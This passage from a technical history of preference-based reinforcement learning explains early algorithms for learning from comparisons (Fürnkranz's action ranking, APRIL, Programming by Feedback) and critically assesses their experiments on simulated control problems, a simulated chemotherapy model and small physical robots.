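Fürnkranz and colleagues explained the difference by measuring how much of the simulation each method could use. The table gives averages for the older method and the full preference-based method:

| Problem | Actions | Usable states, older | Usable states, preference-based | Share of all possible comparisons, older | Share of all possible comparisons, preference-based |
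|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% | 16% | 58% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% | 9% | 31% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

Nine actions form 36 pairs, so in the pendulum problem the preference-based method got about 20 comparisons from an average state, while the older method got the equivalent of about two. The shares of usable states varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 27 percentage points.

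These experiments still used numerical rewards. The pendulum program received 1 for every step with the pole above the horizontal, and the car program received −1 for every step until it got out. The algorithm preferred one action to another when the first action's average return was significantly higher. Fürnkranz and colleagues kept the rewards so that they could compare the algorithm with the older method, which can't run without them. The results show that learning from comparisons can be worthwhile even when rewards are available. In preliminary tests, the researchers also counted wins instead of averaging returns and found much the same pattern.

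In a further experiment, the algorithm simulated and compared two randomly chosen actions in each state instead of simulating all of them. In the pendulum problem with five actions, this took more simulation to reach the same success rate. Simulating all five actions in one state gives up to ten comparisons, whereas simulating two actions in each of five states takes twice as many roll-outs and gives at most five. But the number of comparisons needed for a given success rate was about the same either way. If a person had to make the comparisons, their time would matter more than the simulator's, and the algorithm could spread the comparisons over many states without needing many more of them.

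### Choosing doses for simulated cancer patients

The second study removed numerical rewards from the learning. It used a simulation of chemotherapy from *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* by Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, biostatisticians at the University of North Carolina who published it in 2009. The simulation does not represent any specific cancer. Each patient has a tumour size Y and a toxicity level X, which measures how much the treatment has harmed the patient's general health. Every month for six months, the policy chooses a dose D between 0 and 1, and the two quantities change as follows:

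$$\Delta Y = 0.15\,\max(X, X_0) - 1.2\,(D - 0.5) \quad \text{while } Y > 0$$

$$\Delta X = 0.1\,\max(Y, Y_0) + 1.2\,(D - 0.5)$$

X₀ and Y₀ are the values at the start of treatment. A high dose shrinks the tumour and raises toxicity, and a low dose does the reverse. High toxicity also makes the tumour grow faster, and a large tumour makes toxicity rise faster. If the tumour reaches zero, it does not come back. The risk of death in each month depends on exp(−4 + X + Y), so tumour size and toxicity contribute equally to it.

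For example, suppose a patient has a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. After a month on the maximum dose, the tumour size is 0.975 and toxicity is 1.25. After a month on a dose of 0.1, the tumour size is 2.055 and toxicity is 0.17. Both pairs add up to 2.225, which gives a risk of death of about 16% for the month. The dose terms in the two equations cancel out, so unless a month's dose eliminates the tumour, it can change the risk of death only in later months.

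Zhao and colleagues trained their policy with numerical rewards, including −60 for a death and +15 for a cure. They chose a large penalty for death because survival is the main measure in most late-stage clinical trials, but this doesn't explain why one death should cancel out exactly four cures. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the full reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, and its designers had noticed that these strongly influenced the results.

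The German researchers replaced the scores with a rule for comparing two simulated treatments:

- If the patient survives one treatment and dies under the other, the first is better.
- If the patient dies under both, the treatments are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one treatment is at least as good as the other if its highest toxicity over the six months is no higher and its final tumour is no larger. If each treatment is better on one of these measures, they are incomparable.

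The last part of the rule, known as Pareto dominance, avoids having to decide how much extra toxicity a smaller tumour is worth.

For training, the researchers simulated 1,000 patients with random starting values. Each month, the policy could choose a dose of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0. They left out a dose of zero because doctors commonly continue some chemotherapy to prevent a relapse. In each state, the algorithm simulated ten pairs of treatments for every pair of doses and applied the rule to each pair of treatments. It saved a preference only if one dose won significantly more often. When all ten pairs are comparable, a one-sided test at the researchers' significance level requires at least eight wins.

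Many pairs were probably not comparable, because when two patients both survive, the one who received a higher dose in a given month will often end up with a smaller tumour but higher toxicity. The remaining comparisons may therefore have depended heavily on who died.

The researchers tested the learned policy on 200 new simulated patients, against four constant-dose policies and one that chose doses at random. The learned policy's average toxicity was between those of the constant doses 0.4 and 0.7. No other policy was better on both toxicity and tumour size, but this is a weak result because the same was true of all six policies, including the random one. A mixture of constant doses, such as giving some patients 0.4 throughout and others 0.7, could do better than the random policy on both measures, but no mixture could do better than the learned policy on both. The learned policy also had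 the lowest death rate of the six, and the researchers reported that the differences were statistically significant.

The study did not compare its policy with one trained on Zhao and colleagues' numerical rewards, which would have been the most informative comparison. It shows that an algorithm can learn a sensible treatment policy without those rewards, but not what is gained or lost by dropping them. If the only aim had been to reduce deaths, a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death would also have avoided the arbitrary numbers. The partial order is most useful for the remaining trade-off between toxicity and tumour size, but the study had no independent standard for judging that trade-off.

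The treatment comparisons came from a program that applied the researchers' own rule to simulated patients, not from clinicians. A real doctor might well prefer a much smaller tumour even if toxicity were slightly higher, whereas the rule has no preference in that case. Asking a doctor would have been impractical with this algorithm. Four doses form six pairs, and ten simulated comparisons for each pair make 60 per state. Even with only one state for each of the 1,000 training patients, that is 60,000 judgements in every round of learning. The INRIA group had designed its method for at most a couple of hundred rankings in total.

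### What the method lacked

Fürnkranz and colleagues considered the simulator a strong requirement. The algorithm has to return to the same state repeatedly and try a different action each time, which is rarely possible with a real patient or a swarm of robots. They wanted a version that could learn from ordinary experience as it happened. They also hoped to use the ranking to guide exploration, so that an agent would try its second-ranked action more often than its worst.

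The obstacle was the lack of a preference-based counterpart to the Bellman equation, on which much of ordinary reinforcement learning depends:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \right]$$

The equation defines a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. If the last move to a treasure is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the state one move further back is worth 9, and the one before that 8.1. An agent can use what it learns in one state to update its estimates for others, without simulating every run to the end. Rankings can't be discounted and averaged in this way. The German algorithm avoided the problem by running complete roll-outs from every sample state.

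Fürnkranz and colleagues also did not know when the actions their algorithm learns to prefer in each state make a good policy overall. With numerical rewards, a policy is guaranteed to be optimal if no change of action in any single state would improve it. They left open what conditions preferences between trajectories would have to meet for a similar guarantee to hold.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) gave a partial answer in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*. They considered preferences between probability distributions over trajectories, for tasks with a limited number of steps, and required two conditions. First, the preferences must form a total order, meaning that any two distributions can be compared, ties are allowed, and there are no cycles. Second, the preferences must be consistent. If B is at least as good as A, then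 a coin flip between B and a third distribution C must be at least as good as a coin flip between A and C, and the same must hold for any other odds.

Under these conditions an optimal policy exists, and a local test is enough to identify one. Write D^π(h) for the distribution over trajectories when the agent follows policy π after history h, and D^π(h·a) for the distribution when it first takes action a and then follows π. The policy is optimal if

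$$D^{\pi}(h) \succeq D^{\pi}(h \cdot a) \quad \text{for every reachable history } h \text{ and action } a$$

When a reward function exists, the Bellman equation follows from this result. But the result also covers preferences that no reward function can express. A doctor might care first about the probability of survival and use expected tumour size only to break ties. No set of numerical scores represents this exactly, because any weight on tumour size could outweigh a small enough difference in survival.

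Colaço Carr and colleagues also showed that a total order without consistency does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In their counterexample, an agent should avoid a certain action while it is unsure whether it will reach a particular situation, but should take the action once it is there. The best plan at the start is then no longer the best once the agent arrives, so no policy is optimal throughout.

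The theorem assumes a total order, which rules out incomparable treatments, so it does not cover the German framework in general. It also does not justify counting wins between pairs of runs, because that rule can produce cycles.

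## Choosing which behaviour to show the expert: the APRIL algorithm, 2012

The German algorithm would have needed tens of thousands of judgements from a human expert. The INRIA group was trying to use even fewer judgements than it had in 2011. Its next algorithm, APRIL (for "active preference-learning based reinforcement learning"), keeps the ranking support vector machine, which here learns from comparisons of each new run with the best one so far. APRIL differs from the 2011 method only in how it chooses the next demonstration.

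Akrour and colleagues replaced the 2011 diversity bonus with a criterion from research on recommender systems. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) had studied this criterion in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* as a way to decide which products to show a customer.

### A good policy without an accurate utility

In active learning, the algorithm chooses its own questions, usually to learn something accurately everywhere. But a robot that has to cross a maze only needs to find one good behaviour, so the learned utility only has to be accurate enough for that. The robot doesn't need to know, for example, whether the expert dislikes spinning on the spot more than bumping into walls. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh had already taken this view in a program that helped people find an image rendering they liked, because modelling all of a person's preferences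 would take needless effort.

After the expert has made a few comparisons, many sets of weights still fit all the answers. The 2011 method used only one of these sets, whereas APRIL's criterion takes all of them into account. Akrour and colleagues assumed that at least one set always fits, because there are far fewer comparisons than clusters of sensor readings, each of which has its own weight.

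Any new run u divides these remaining utilities into two parts. The first, W⁺, contains the utilities that score u above the best run so far, u\*. The second, W⁻, contains the others. Once the expert has compared the two runs, the algorithm can discard one part. If the only aim were to narrow down the possibilities, the robot should show a run that splits them in half, as a good player does in Twenty Questions. The expected utility of selection also takes account of how good the preferred run is likely to be:

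$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max(\langle w,u\rangle, \langle w,u^*\rangle)\right]$$

$$= \Pr(W^+)\,\mathbb{E}[\langle w,u\rangle \mid W^+] + \Pr(W^-)\,\mathbb{E}[\langle w,u^*\rangle \mid W^-]$$

In words: for each remaining utility, take the score of whichever run it ranks higher, then average these scores over all the remaining utilities.

### Why the highest-scoring option can be a poor query

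Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, give an example with four laptops, each described by battery life and speed. The customer is equally likely to be a video editor who cares only about speed, a traveller who cares only about battery life, or a balanced user who gives battery life a weight of 0.52 and speed 0.48. Suppose the customer has seen laptop B and the program has to choose another laptop to compare with it.

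| Laptop (battery, speed) | Editor's score | Traveller's score | Balanced user's score | Average score | EUS when shown against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.05, 1) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.506 | 0.519 | 0.683 |
| B (0.5, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.548 | 0.549 | – |
| C (0.6, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.552 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| D (1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.531 | 0.716 |

Laptop C has the highest average score, but it is so similar to B that the customer gains little from seeing it. D is nearly useless to a video editor, who would keep B, but it is perfect for a traveller, so D is the best choice by this criterion. A, C and D each split the three types of customer one against two, so a rule based only on how evenly a laptop splits the customers could not choose between them.

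The criterion also favours new behaviour, as the old diversity bonus did. In the RiverSwim problem, the utility learned by the 2011 method gave no weight to the last position because no demonstration had reached it. Some of the utilities that agree with the ranking give that position a positive weight, so a swimmer who reaches it beats the previous best, while others give it a negative weight, in which case the previous best remains and nothing is lost. On average, reaching the new position is therefore worth more than repeating the old run.

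But the expected utility of selection counts only the better of the two options shown, not what the program could recommend after learning the customer's answer. By a measure that includes that recommendation, showing C is slightly better than showing D (by about 0.01), because a customer who prefers B to C must be a video editor and should get A. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the two measures agree on the best pair, here A and D, if the program can choose both options and the customer makes no mistakes.

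APRIL chooses only one of the two runs the expert compares. The other is always the best run so far, which saves the expert from watching two new runs each time. Viappiani and Boutilier also showed that a program gets at least 75% of the best possible value if it first takes the option with the highest expected score and then adds the best partner for it. The best run so far usually has a high expected score too, and in 2014 Akrour and colleagues used this to argue that always including it loses little value, though they left a precise bound for later work.

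### Two approximations

The average is easy to calculate for three types of customer, but a robot's learned utility has a weight for every cluster of sensor readings. The remaining utilities therefore fill a continuous region with perhaps hundreds of dimensions, and averaging over it exactly is impractical. The runs, unlike the laptops, also don't exist in advance. As in 2011, the robot has to try out candidate policies, several times each if chance affects the results, and APRIL averages an approximate version of the criterion over the runs.

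The first approximation replaces each part of the region with a single set of weights. To get w⁺, the algorithm adds the hypothetical answer "u is better than u\*" to the expert's real answers and solves the support vector problem again. It gets w⁻ the same way, using the opposite answer. Each solution is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside its part, and approximates the part's centre of mass. The ball's centre tends to be further from the centre of mass in higher dimensions.

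The second approximation concerns the probability of each part. The support vector machine minimises a quantity F, made up of the size of the weights and a penalty for violating the expert's answers. If a hypothetical answer fits easily with the earlier ones, small weights are enough and F is low. If it hardly fits, F is high, which suggests that few of the remaining utilities agree with it. Akrour and colleagues used 1/F in place of the probability:

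$$\mathrm{AEUS}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{F(w^+)}\langle w^+,u\rangle + \frac{1}{F(w^-)}\langle w^-,u^*\rangle\right]$$

If F is 2 for one part and 8 for the other, their factors are 0.5 and 0.125. Unlike probabilities, these factors don't add up to 1, so a candidate's total can also be high because its factors are large. The formula is a rough but workable approximation of the expected utility of selection.

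### Testing the approximation by itself

Akrour and colleagues first tested the criterion on 1,000 random points that represented behaviours, without a robot or a policy. They drew a hidden utility at random. At each step the algorithm picked the point with the highest approximate value, and a simulated expert compared it with the best point so far. The researchers then measured how well the best point scored on the hidden utility. They ran the test 101 times in each of 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions.

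For comparison, they estimated the exact criterion from 10,000 sampled utilities. They also tried picking points at random and picking the points with the largest single coordinate. The second method worked surprisingly well at first, especially in few dimensions.

The approximation stayed close to the sampled version but became less accurate as the number of dimensions grew. The sampled version also got worse, because 10,000 samples cover a larger space more thinly. Random choice caught up in higher dimensions. This matters for robots, because the 2011 maze experiment had allowed for up to about 1,000 clusters, ten times the largest number of dimensions tested here. Real runs may vary in far fewer ways than random points, but the test could not show whether they do.

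### Cancer treatment and the mountain car

Akrour and colleagues tested the full algorithm on two problems the German group had also worked on. In both, a small neural network set the action, with 397 adjustable weights for the cancer problem and 37 for the mountain car. A simulated expert made the comparisons, and the results are averages over 101 runs.

They changed the cancer simulation so that treatment lasted 12 months instead of six, the dose could take any value between 0 and 1, and in some versions random noise affected the patient's condition. The simulated expert preferred whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. Under this rule, one unit of toxicity always counts the same as one unit of tumour size, which fixes in advance the trade-off that Fürnkranz and colleagues had wanted to leave open.

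In the mountain car problem, the simulated expert preferred the run that reached the top sooner. If neither run got there within 1,000 steps, it preferred the one that had come closer to the top at any point, so the algorithm could also learn from comparing two failed runs.

The main competitor was an inverse reinforcement learning method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had published in 2004. It finds a reward under which the expert's trajectory beats every policy found so far, computes the best policy for that reward, and repeats. The other competitor was CMA-ES, a general-purpose evolution strategy that does not learn a utility.

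| Problem | Inverse reinforcement learning | APRIL | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | Best policy at iteration 2 | Caught up after 15 comparisons | Stayed far behind |
| Mountain car | Best policy after 7 iterations on average | Caught up after 15 comparisons | Never caught up |

The cancer problem was probably easy for inverse reinforcement learning because the expert's trajectory spends so much time in the state with no tumour and no toxicity. The method gives that state the highest weight and then looks for policies that reach it quickly. In the mountain car problem, the run stops at the top, so the goal never appears in the description of the trajectory. The right reward would have to give every other state a negative weight.

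The iteration counts for the two methods measure different things. Each of APRIL's 15 iterations requires a person to watch a run and give a yes-or-no answer. Inverse reinforcement learning needs no human input after the start, but someone must first provide a near-optimal trajectory. Akrour and colleagues wanted to know how many yes-or-no answers could replace that trajectory, and for these two problems it took about 15.

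### How far "a couple of dozen" goes

Akrour and colleagues concluded that a couple of dozen comparisons can be enough to learn a competent policy. Fifteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possibilities, far too few to specify 397 network weights. The method works because the robot does most of the searching and the expert only has to indicate which kinds of behaviour are better. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a task is for the expert. Both test problems have only two quantities to keep track of and a clear measure of progress.

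Akrour and colleagues had less encouraging results in 2013, when they tested APRIL's successor on a simulated grid of 25 squares. A robot had to reach a goal although half its moves failed. After 60 answers from the simulated expert, only 75% of the runs had produced the target behaviour. Akrour and colleagues suspected that they had sampled too few possible utilities. They also thought the simulated expert should have rewarded staying at the goal as well as reaching it early.

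The 2012 experiments also didn't measure how much the new criterion contributed. On the cancer and mountain car problems, Akrour and colleagues didn't compare APRIL with their 2011 method or with a version that chose its demonstrations at random. Some of APRIL's advantage over CMA-ES must come from having a learned utility at all, which the 2011 method already had.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli at Oregon State University did compare their queries with random ones that year, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They showed a simulated expert pairs of short clips that began in the same state. Their best method chose the query expected to change the algorithm's beliefs about the target policy the most. In their version of the mountain car problem, 50 of these queries did as well as more than 500 random ones. Many of the random pairs looked almost identical,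 so the answers carried little information.

Choosing the queries helped only slightly on two other problems, swinging up a jointed robot and balancing a bicycle. With random queries, the learner already solved the robot problem after about 25 answers. For the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues had started all the clips near a balanced position, where bad riding is easy to spot. Choosing the queries seems to help most when informative comparisons are rare.

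APRIL's method of choosing queries also requires extra computation, which helps explain why later systems did not simply adopt it. To use this method, a system based on deep neural networks would have to solve a new reinforcement learning problem between one question and the next, and Akrour said in 2024 that deep reinforcement learning is slow and can be unreliable.

### Missing guarantees and long demonstrations

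Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that their approximation lacks the guarantees of the exact criterion. They had not proved that APRIL converges to a good policy. The algorithm treats every answer from the expert as correct, and they had not analysed what happens when the expert ranks two runs wrongly. They hoped to reduce the computation by dropping weak candidates after a few trial runs instead of evaluating all of them equally.

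Akrour and colleagues also repeated their 2011 proposal to learn from fragments of a run, which might let the robot learn separate skills and combine them. Wilson and colleagues used short clips more directly, most of them only 10 or 20 steps long. But their method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and somebody has to know which states are worth starting from. In 2014 Akrour and colleagues wrote that this required considerable expertise, and conceded that APRIL's long demonstrations made ranking errors more likely.

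## Allowing for an expert who makes mistakes: Programming by Feedback, 2013 and 2014

APRIL treated every answer from the expert as correct, but that assumption failed when Akrour and colleagues tried the algorithm on a physical robot. They spent 2013 and 2014 on a replacement. The first version, MAY, and a revised one, Interactive Bayesian Policy Search, both date from 2013. *Interactive Robot Education*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, describes the revised version. *Programming by Feedback*, written by the same three with Jean-Christophe Souplet, followed at ICML in Beijing in 2014.

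The new algorithms learn the same form of utility as APRIL and use the same type of query, but they also model how often the expert answers wrongly and on which comparisons.

### Hard comparisons at the start and at the end

Akrour and colleagues expected the most trouble early and late in training. At first, nearly every run is bad, so the expert has little reason to prefer one over another. For example, a robot that should drive up to another robot may hit a wall in one run and spin on the spot in the next. Late in training, the expert can easily miss a small difference because nearly every run is good. The researchers also worried that a person who sees no progress may get discouraged and start answering carelessly, which makes the next runs worse.

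The expert can't skip the hard comparisons. Treating all the early runs as equally bad gives the robot no hint of where to go, so it has to find the target by luck. It may also never learn to stay at the target, instead of passing through, if all the late runs count as equally good.

The MAY program allowed the expert to answer "neither better nor worse". It recorded this as two contradictory answers, one rating each run as better, which favours utilities that give both runs about the same score. Interactive Bayesian Policy Search returned to accepting only "better" or "worse".

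People can also give wrong answers because they consistently prefer behaviour that doesn't serve their own goal. A program that receives only the answers can't detect this, so the error models below describe only how consistent people are.

### What each method asks of the person

The 2014 paper orders existing methods by how much expertise they require and how much they leave to the machine. *Learning with the human in the loop*, a set of slides by Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015), adds a final step, allowing for the expert's mistakes.

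| Method | What the person does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Gives every state a reward | Computes the best policy for those rewards |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrates a near-optimal run | Imitates the run, exactly or with variations |
| Co-active learning | Corrects or improves the machine's runs | Learns a utility and produces runs that score well |
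| APRIL | Says which of two runs is better | Also chooses runs that help it learn the utility |
| Programming by Feedback | Does the same, with some mistakes | Also allows for the mistakes |

Jain, Joachims and Saxena applied co-active learning to robot arms in 2013. The person's corrections show the machine better behaviour directly, whereas a machine given only comparisons has to find that behaviour itself. Corrections therefore make the machine less likely to get stuck with a mediocre policy that no small change improves.

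This ordering does not account for effort. Someone who knows how to correct a run might finish after a few corrections, while a less skilled person watches 30 runs.

### Three models of a wrong answer

If the expert's true utility has unknown weights w\*, the difference in utility between two runs y and y′ is z = ⟨w\*, y − y′⟩, which is positive if y is better. An error model gives the probability that the expert says "y is better" for each value of z.

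The Gaussian model assumes that the expert perceives the gap with a random error drawn from a normal distribution. The Luce-Shepard rule, from mathematical psychology, assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

$$P_{\text{Gauss}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sigma}\right), \qquad P_{\text{Luce-Shepard}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The standard deviation σ and the "temperature" T determine how error-prone the expert is.

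Akrour and colleagues used what they called a ridge model, in which errors occur only when the gap is smaller than a threshold δ:

$$P_{\text{ridge}} = \begin{cases} 0 & z < -\delta \\[2pt] \dfrac{\delta+z}{2\delta} & -\delta \le z \le \delta \\[2pt] 1 & z > \delta \end{cases}$$

With σ, T and δ all set to 0.5, the models give these probabilities of a correct answer:

| Gap z | Gaussian | Luce-Shepard | Ridge |
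|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1 |

In all three models, errors are most likely when the runs are close in quality, but only the ridge model rules them out completely when the gap is large. People sometimes press the wrong button even on an easy comparison. In their 2017 paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind allowed for this by adding a constant chance of error to a Luce-Shepard-type rule.

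Somebody has to choose σ or T, and a few dozen answers are too few to estimate either well. The ridge model avoids this practical problem because the program can average over all possible thresholds using a simple formula.

### When the threshold is unknown

Akrour and colleagues assumed a new threshold for every answer, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum M. If the program instead assumed one fixed threshold per expert, a single large mistake would force it either to treat the expert as unreliable on every comparison or to infer the wrong utility. Assuming a new threshold each time may slow down learning, but it also covers people who change their minds and several people who take turns.

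To find the probability of a correct answer for a gap z between 0 and M, split the thresholds into two groups. Those below z always produce the correct answer. Those above z produce it with probability (δ + z)/2δ, or ½ + z/2δ. Averaging over all of them gives:

$$P(z) = \frac{1}{M}\left[\int_0^{z} 1\, d\delta + \int_z^{M}\left(\frac12 + \frac{z}{2\delta}\right) d\delta\right]$$

$$= \frac{1}{M}\left[z + \frac{M-z}{2} + \frac{z}{2}\ln\frac{M}{z}\right] = \frac12 + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{z}\right)$$

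For M = 1 and a gap of z = 0.25, the probability is 0.5 + 0.125 × (1 + 1.386), or about 0.80. It rises to about 0.92 for a gap of 0.5 and reaches 1 when the gap equals M.

M is in the same units as the utility, which makes it easier to choose than a temperature. If a run's features are time shares that add up to 1 and the weight vector has length 1, the utilities of two runs can differ by at most √2. Setting M to half of that assumes the expert never misjudges a pair whose utilities differ by more than half the maximum.

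### Updating on answers that may be wrong

Before the first answer, the program treats all weight vectors of length 1 as equally probable. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every vector by the probability that an expert with those weights would have given that answer, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\theta_t(w) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left[\frac12 + \frac{z_i(w)}{2M}\left(1+\ln\frac{M}{|z_i(w)|}\right)\right]$$

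Here zᵢ(w) is the gap, according to w, between the run the expert preferred in answer i and the other run. Gaps above M count as M, and gaps below −M count as −M.

Suppose only two utilities are possible, M is 1, and the true utility puts run A ahead of run B by 0.25 while the false one puts B ahead by the same amount. If the expert mistakenly chooses B, the false utility becomes four times as probable as the true one (0.80 against 0.20). Suppose the two utilities also disagree about the next pair, this time by 0.5 in each direction, and the expert answers correctly. That answer favours the true utility by 12 to 1, which leaves it ahead by about 3 to 1 after both answers. In the noiseless setting that APRIL assumed, the first answer would have ruled out the true utility permanently.

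In practice, the program works with a large sample of utilities, each with its own probability. As answers come in, most of these utilities become so improbable that only a few still matter. The group had suspected this problem when MAY did poorly on a simulated grid, so Interactive Bayesian Policy Search drew a new sample whenever too few utilities still mattered.

### Choosing the next run as if the answer will be correct

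The program allows for the expert's errors when it learns from an answer. To choose what to show next, however, it uses the expected utility of selection and assumes that the expert's next answer will be correct.

Akrour and colleagues calculated how much loss this simplification can cause. The expert picks the worse of two runs with probability 1 − P(z), and the loss is then the gap z, so the expected loss is z(1 − P(z)). As the gap grows, errors become rarer but each one causes a larger loss. The expected loss peaks at M/19.6, or about 0.051 for M = 1, when the gap is about 0.28M and the expert errs about 18% of the time.

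When the program can choose both runs, a query picked in this way is therefore worth at most M/19.6 less than the best possible query. The loss is that large only if the gap is near its worst value under nearly all the remaining utilities. But the bound stays the same throughout training, so it guarantees little near the end, when the remaining improvements may be smaller than 0.05.

The simplification lets the program find the next policy by solving a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems:

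1. Draw one utility at random, according to the current probabilities, and find the best policy for it.
2. Take all the utilities that rank this policy's average run above the best run so far, and average their weights.
3. Find the best policy for the averaged weights, and return to step 2 until the expected utility of selection stops rising.

The criterion never falls from one round to the next, but the search can still get stuck, so the program repeats it from ten random starting points. Each search took fewer than ten rounds.

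### Teaching two physical robots

Only two of the experiments took place on physical robots:

| Task | Who answered | Number of trials | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-puck drives up to another robot | The authors | 5 | 5 |
| Nao reaches a target posture, 13 states | Not stated, presumably a person | 5 in total for the Nao | 10 |
| Nao reaches a target posture, 20 states | Not stated, presumably a person | 5 in total for the Nao | 24 |
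| Grid of 25 squares | Simulated expert | 21 | 30 |
| Inverted pendulum | Simulated expert | 48 | 2 |
| Bicycle | Simulated expert | 21 | 15 |

The e-puck task was a simplified version of docking, in which swarm robots join up to form a larger one. The program reduced each image from the robot's small camera to one of five distances and one of three directions to the other robot's lights. This gave 15 states, and a sixteenth meant that nothing was in sight. After each run of 80 time steps, the judge triggered the robot's front sensors for "better" or its back sensors for "worse", then returned the robot to the start.

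In one of the five trials, the judge's third answer was wrong. The weight for "nothing in sight" rose above all the others, so the program rewarded losing the target, and the robot's policy went wrong. The policy recovered after one more answer. This recovery is encouraging, but it is only one case, on a task that Akrour and colleagues called easy because the robot can reach its target without ever losing sight of it.

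The Nao is a humanoid robot 58 cm tall. The program had to bring it to a target state, such as a raised hand, using three actions and runs of ten steps. It first estimated how the actions change the robot's state from 1,000 random moves. With 13 states, the target was at least five actions away, and the program needed 10 answers. With 20 states, the target was at least ten actions away, so a run reached it only if it contained no wasted move, and the program needed 24. (The 2015 slides give 12 and 25.)

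Akrour and colleagues concluded that a person can teach a robot simple behaviours within minutes. They didn't report how often the person judging the Nao was wrong. Their conference poster says that "all experts (and us) made mistakes", which suggests that people outside the group also gave answers, but the poster gives no error rates.

### The pendulum and the bicycle

In the inverted pendulum problem, the simulated expert preferred the run that kept the pole up longer, except when it made a random error. The program needed two answers on average, however error-prone the expert was. This was due more to how the program described each run than to how it handled errors. It described a run by the time spent near each of nine points, one of them close to the balanced position, so it mainly had to learn to give that point a high weight.

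Riding a bicycle was a harder test, because the rider could continuously vary both the force on the handlebars and their body position. The policy was a neural network with 210 weights. The rider typically either fell within 300 steps or stayed up for the full 30,000. The program needed 15 answers with M = 1, which the authors considered a low level of error for this task. They reported that results worsened gradually as errors increased.

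The reinforcement learning method used for the pendulum couldn't turn the learned utility into a decent bicycle rider, so they switched to CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, which tried out policies in a simulator.

Akrour and colleagues compared these results with Wilson's method, which needed about 15 queries for the pendulum and 20 for the bicycle. But Wilson's queries mostly used short clips, so a person judging full runs might answer fewer queries but spend far more time watching.

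### What happens when the program assumes too many errors

The grid world was the only experiment that separated the expert's real error level from the level the program assumed. The robot had to get from the centre of the grid to a corner, and half its moves failed, as in MAY's test. The true utility was highest in that corner and halved with each step away from it.

The researchers set a maximum threshold M_E for the simulated expert and an assumed maximum M_A for the program. Each was 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and M_A was never below M_E. Across the six resulting combinations, the program's setting for the expert's reliability ranged from correct, with M_A equal to M_E, to a maximum threshold four times too high.

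The expert's actual reliability mattered most. The program learned faster from a reliable expert it badly underrated (M_E = 0.25, M_A = 1) than from a less reliable one it rated correctly (both 0.5). However, Sebag and colleagues noted that in the short run, the program could do better with a mildly unreliable expert it rated correctly than with a more reliable one it underrated.

M_A also affected how many mistakes the expert made, which surprised the researchers. With M_E fixed at 0.25, the simulated expert erred more often when M_A was 1 than when it was 0.25. When the program assumes a high error rate, it changes its probabilities only a little after each answer, so it improves slowly and keeps asking the expert to compare runs of similar quality, which the expert is most likely to misjudge. With a lower M_A, the program learns faster and its next runs are easier to compare.

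Akrour and colleagues called this a cumulative advantage or disadvantage. They stressed the importance of a good start, since the expert made the most mistakes on the poor early runs. They wrote that the effect occurs whatever the expert's true reliability, but their plotted error rates allow a direct comparison only for M_E = 0.25.

The expert was a program whose errors were assumed to depend only on the gap, and the effect follows from that assumption. As Sebag and colleagues pointed out, nothing psychological was involved. A real person might get bored by similar runs and make even more mistakes, or might look more carefully.

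The experiment also can't show what happens when the program assumes too few errors, because the researchers never set M_A below M_E. The ridge model is most vulnerable in that case. Suppose the program assumes a maximum threshold of 0.25 but the expert's real maximum is 0.5. With a gap of 0.3, the expert errs about one time in 20. The program assigns such an error zero probability, so a single one permanently rules out the true utility, however many correct answers follow. The poster's advice to trust the expert only "to a limited extent" is sensible, but it is based on the mistakes the group saw with the robots, not on a measured comparison.

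Similar runs are still a problem for methods based on neural networks. Driss and colleagues observed that a policy trained on the current learned utility tends to produce them, which makes the next comparisons less informative and harder to judge. Many recent systems represent uncertainty by training several networks on the same answers, instead of keeping thousands of weighted utilities. In Driss and colleagues' tests, these networks ended up with nearly the same scores, and agents trained on them explored little more than a single agent that ignored uncertainty, so the team added an explicit diversity bonus.

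## Comparing whole policies without a score: the racing method of Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2013 and 2014

While the INRIA group fitted scores to the expert's answers, Hüllermeier's group in Marburg kept working without scores and moved from ranking actions to comparing whole policies. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues presented a first version, *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, at the September 2013 workshop. They published the full version, *Preference-based reinforcement learning: evolutionary direct policy search using a preference-based racing algorithm*, in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2014.

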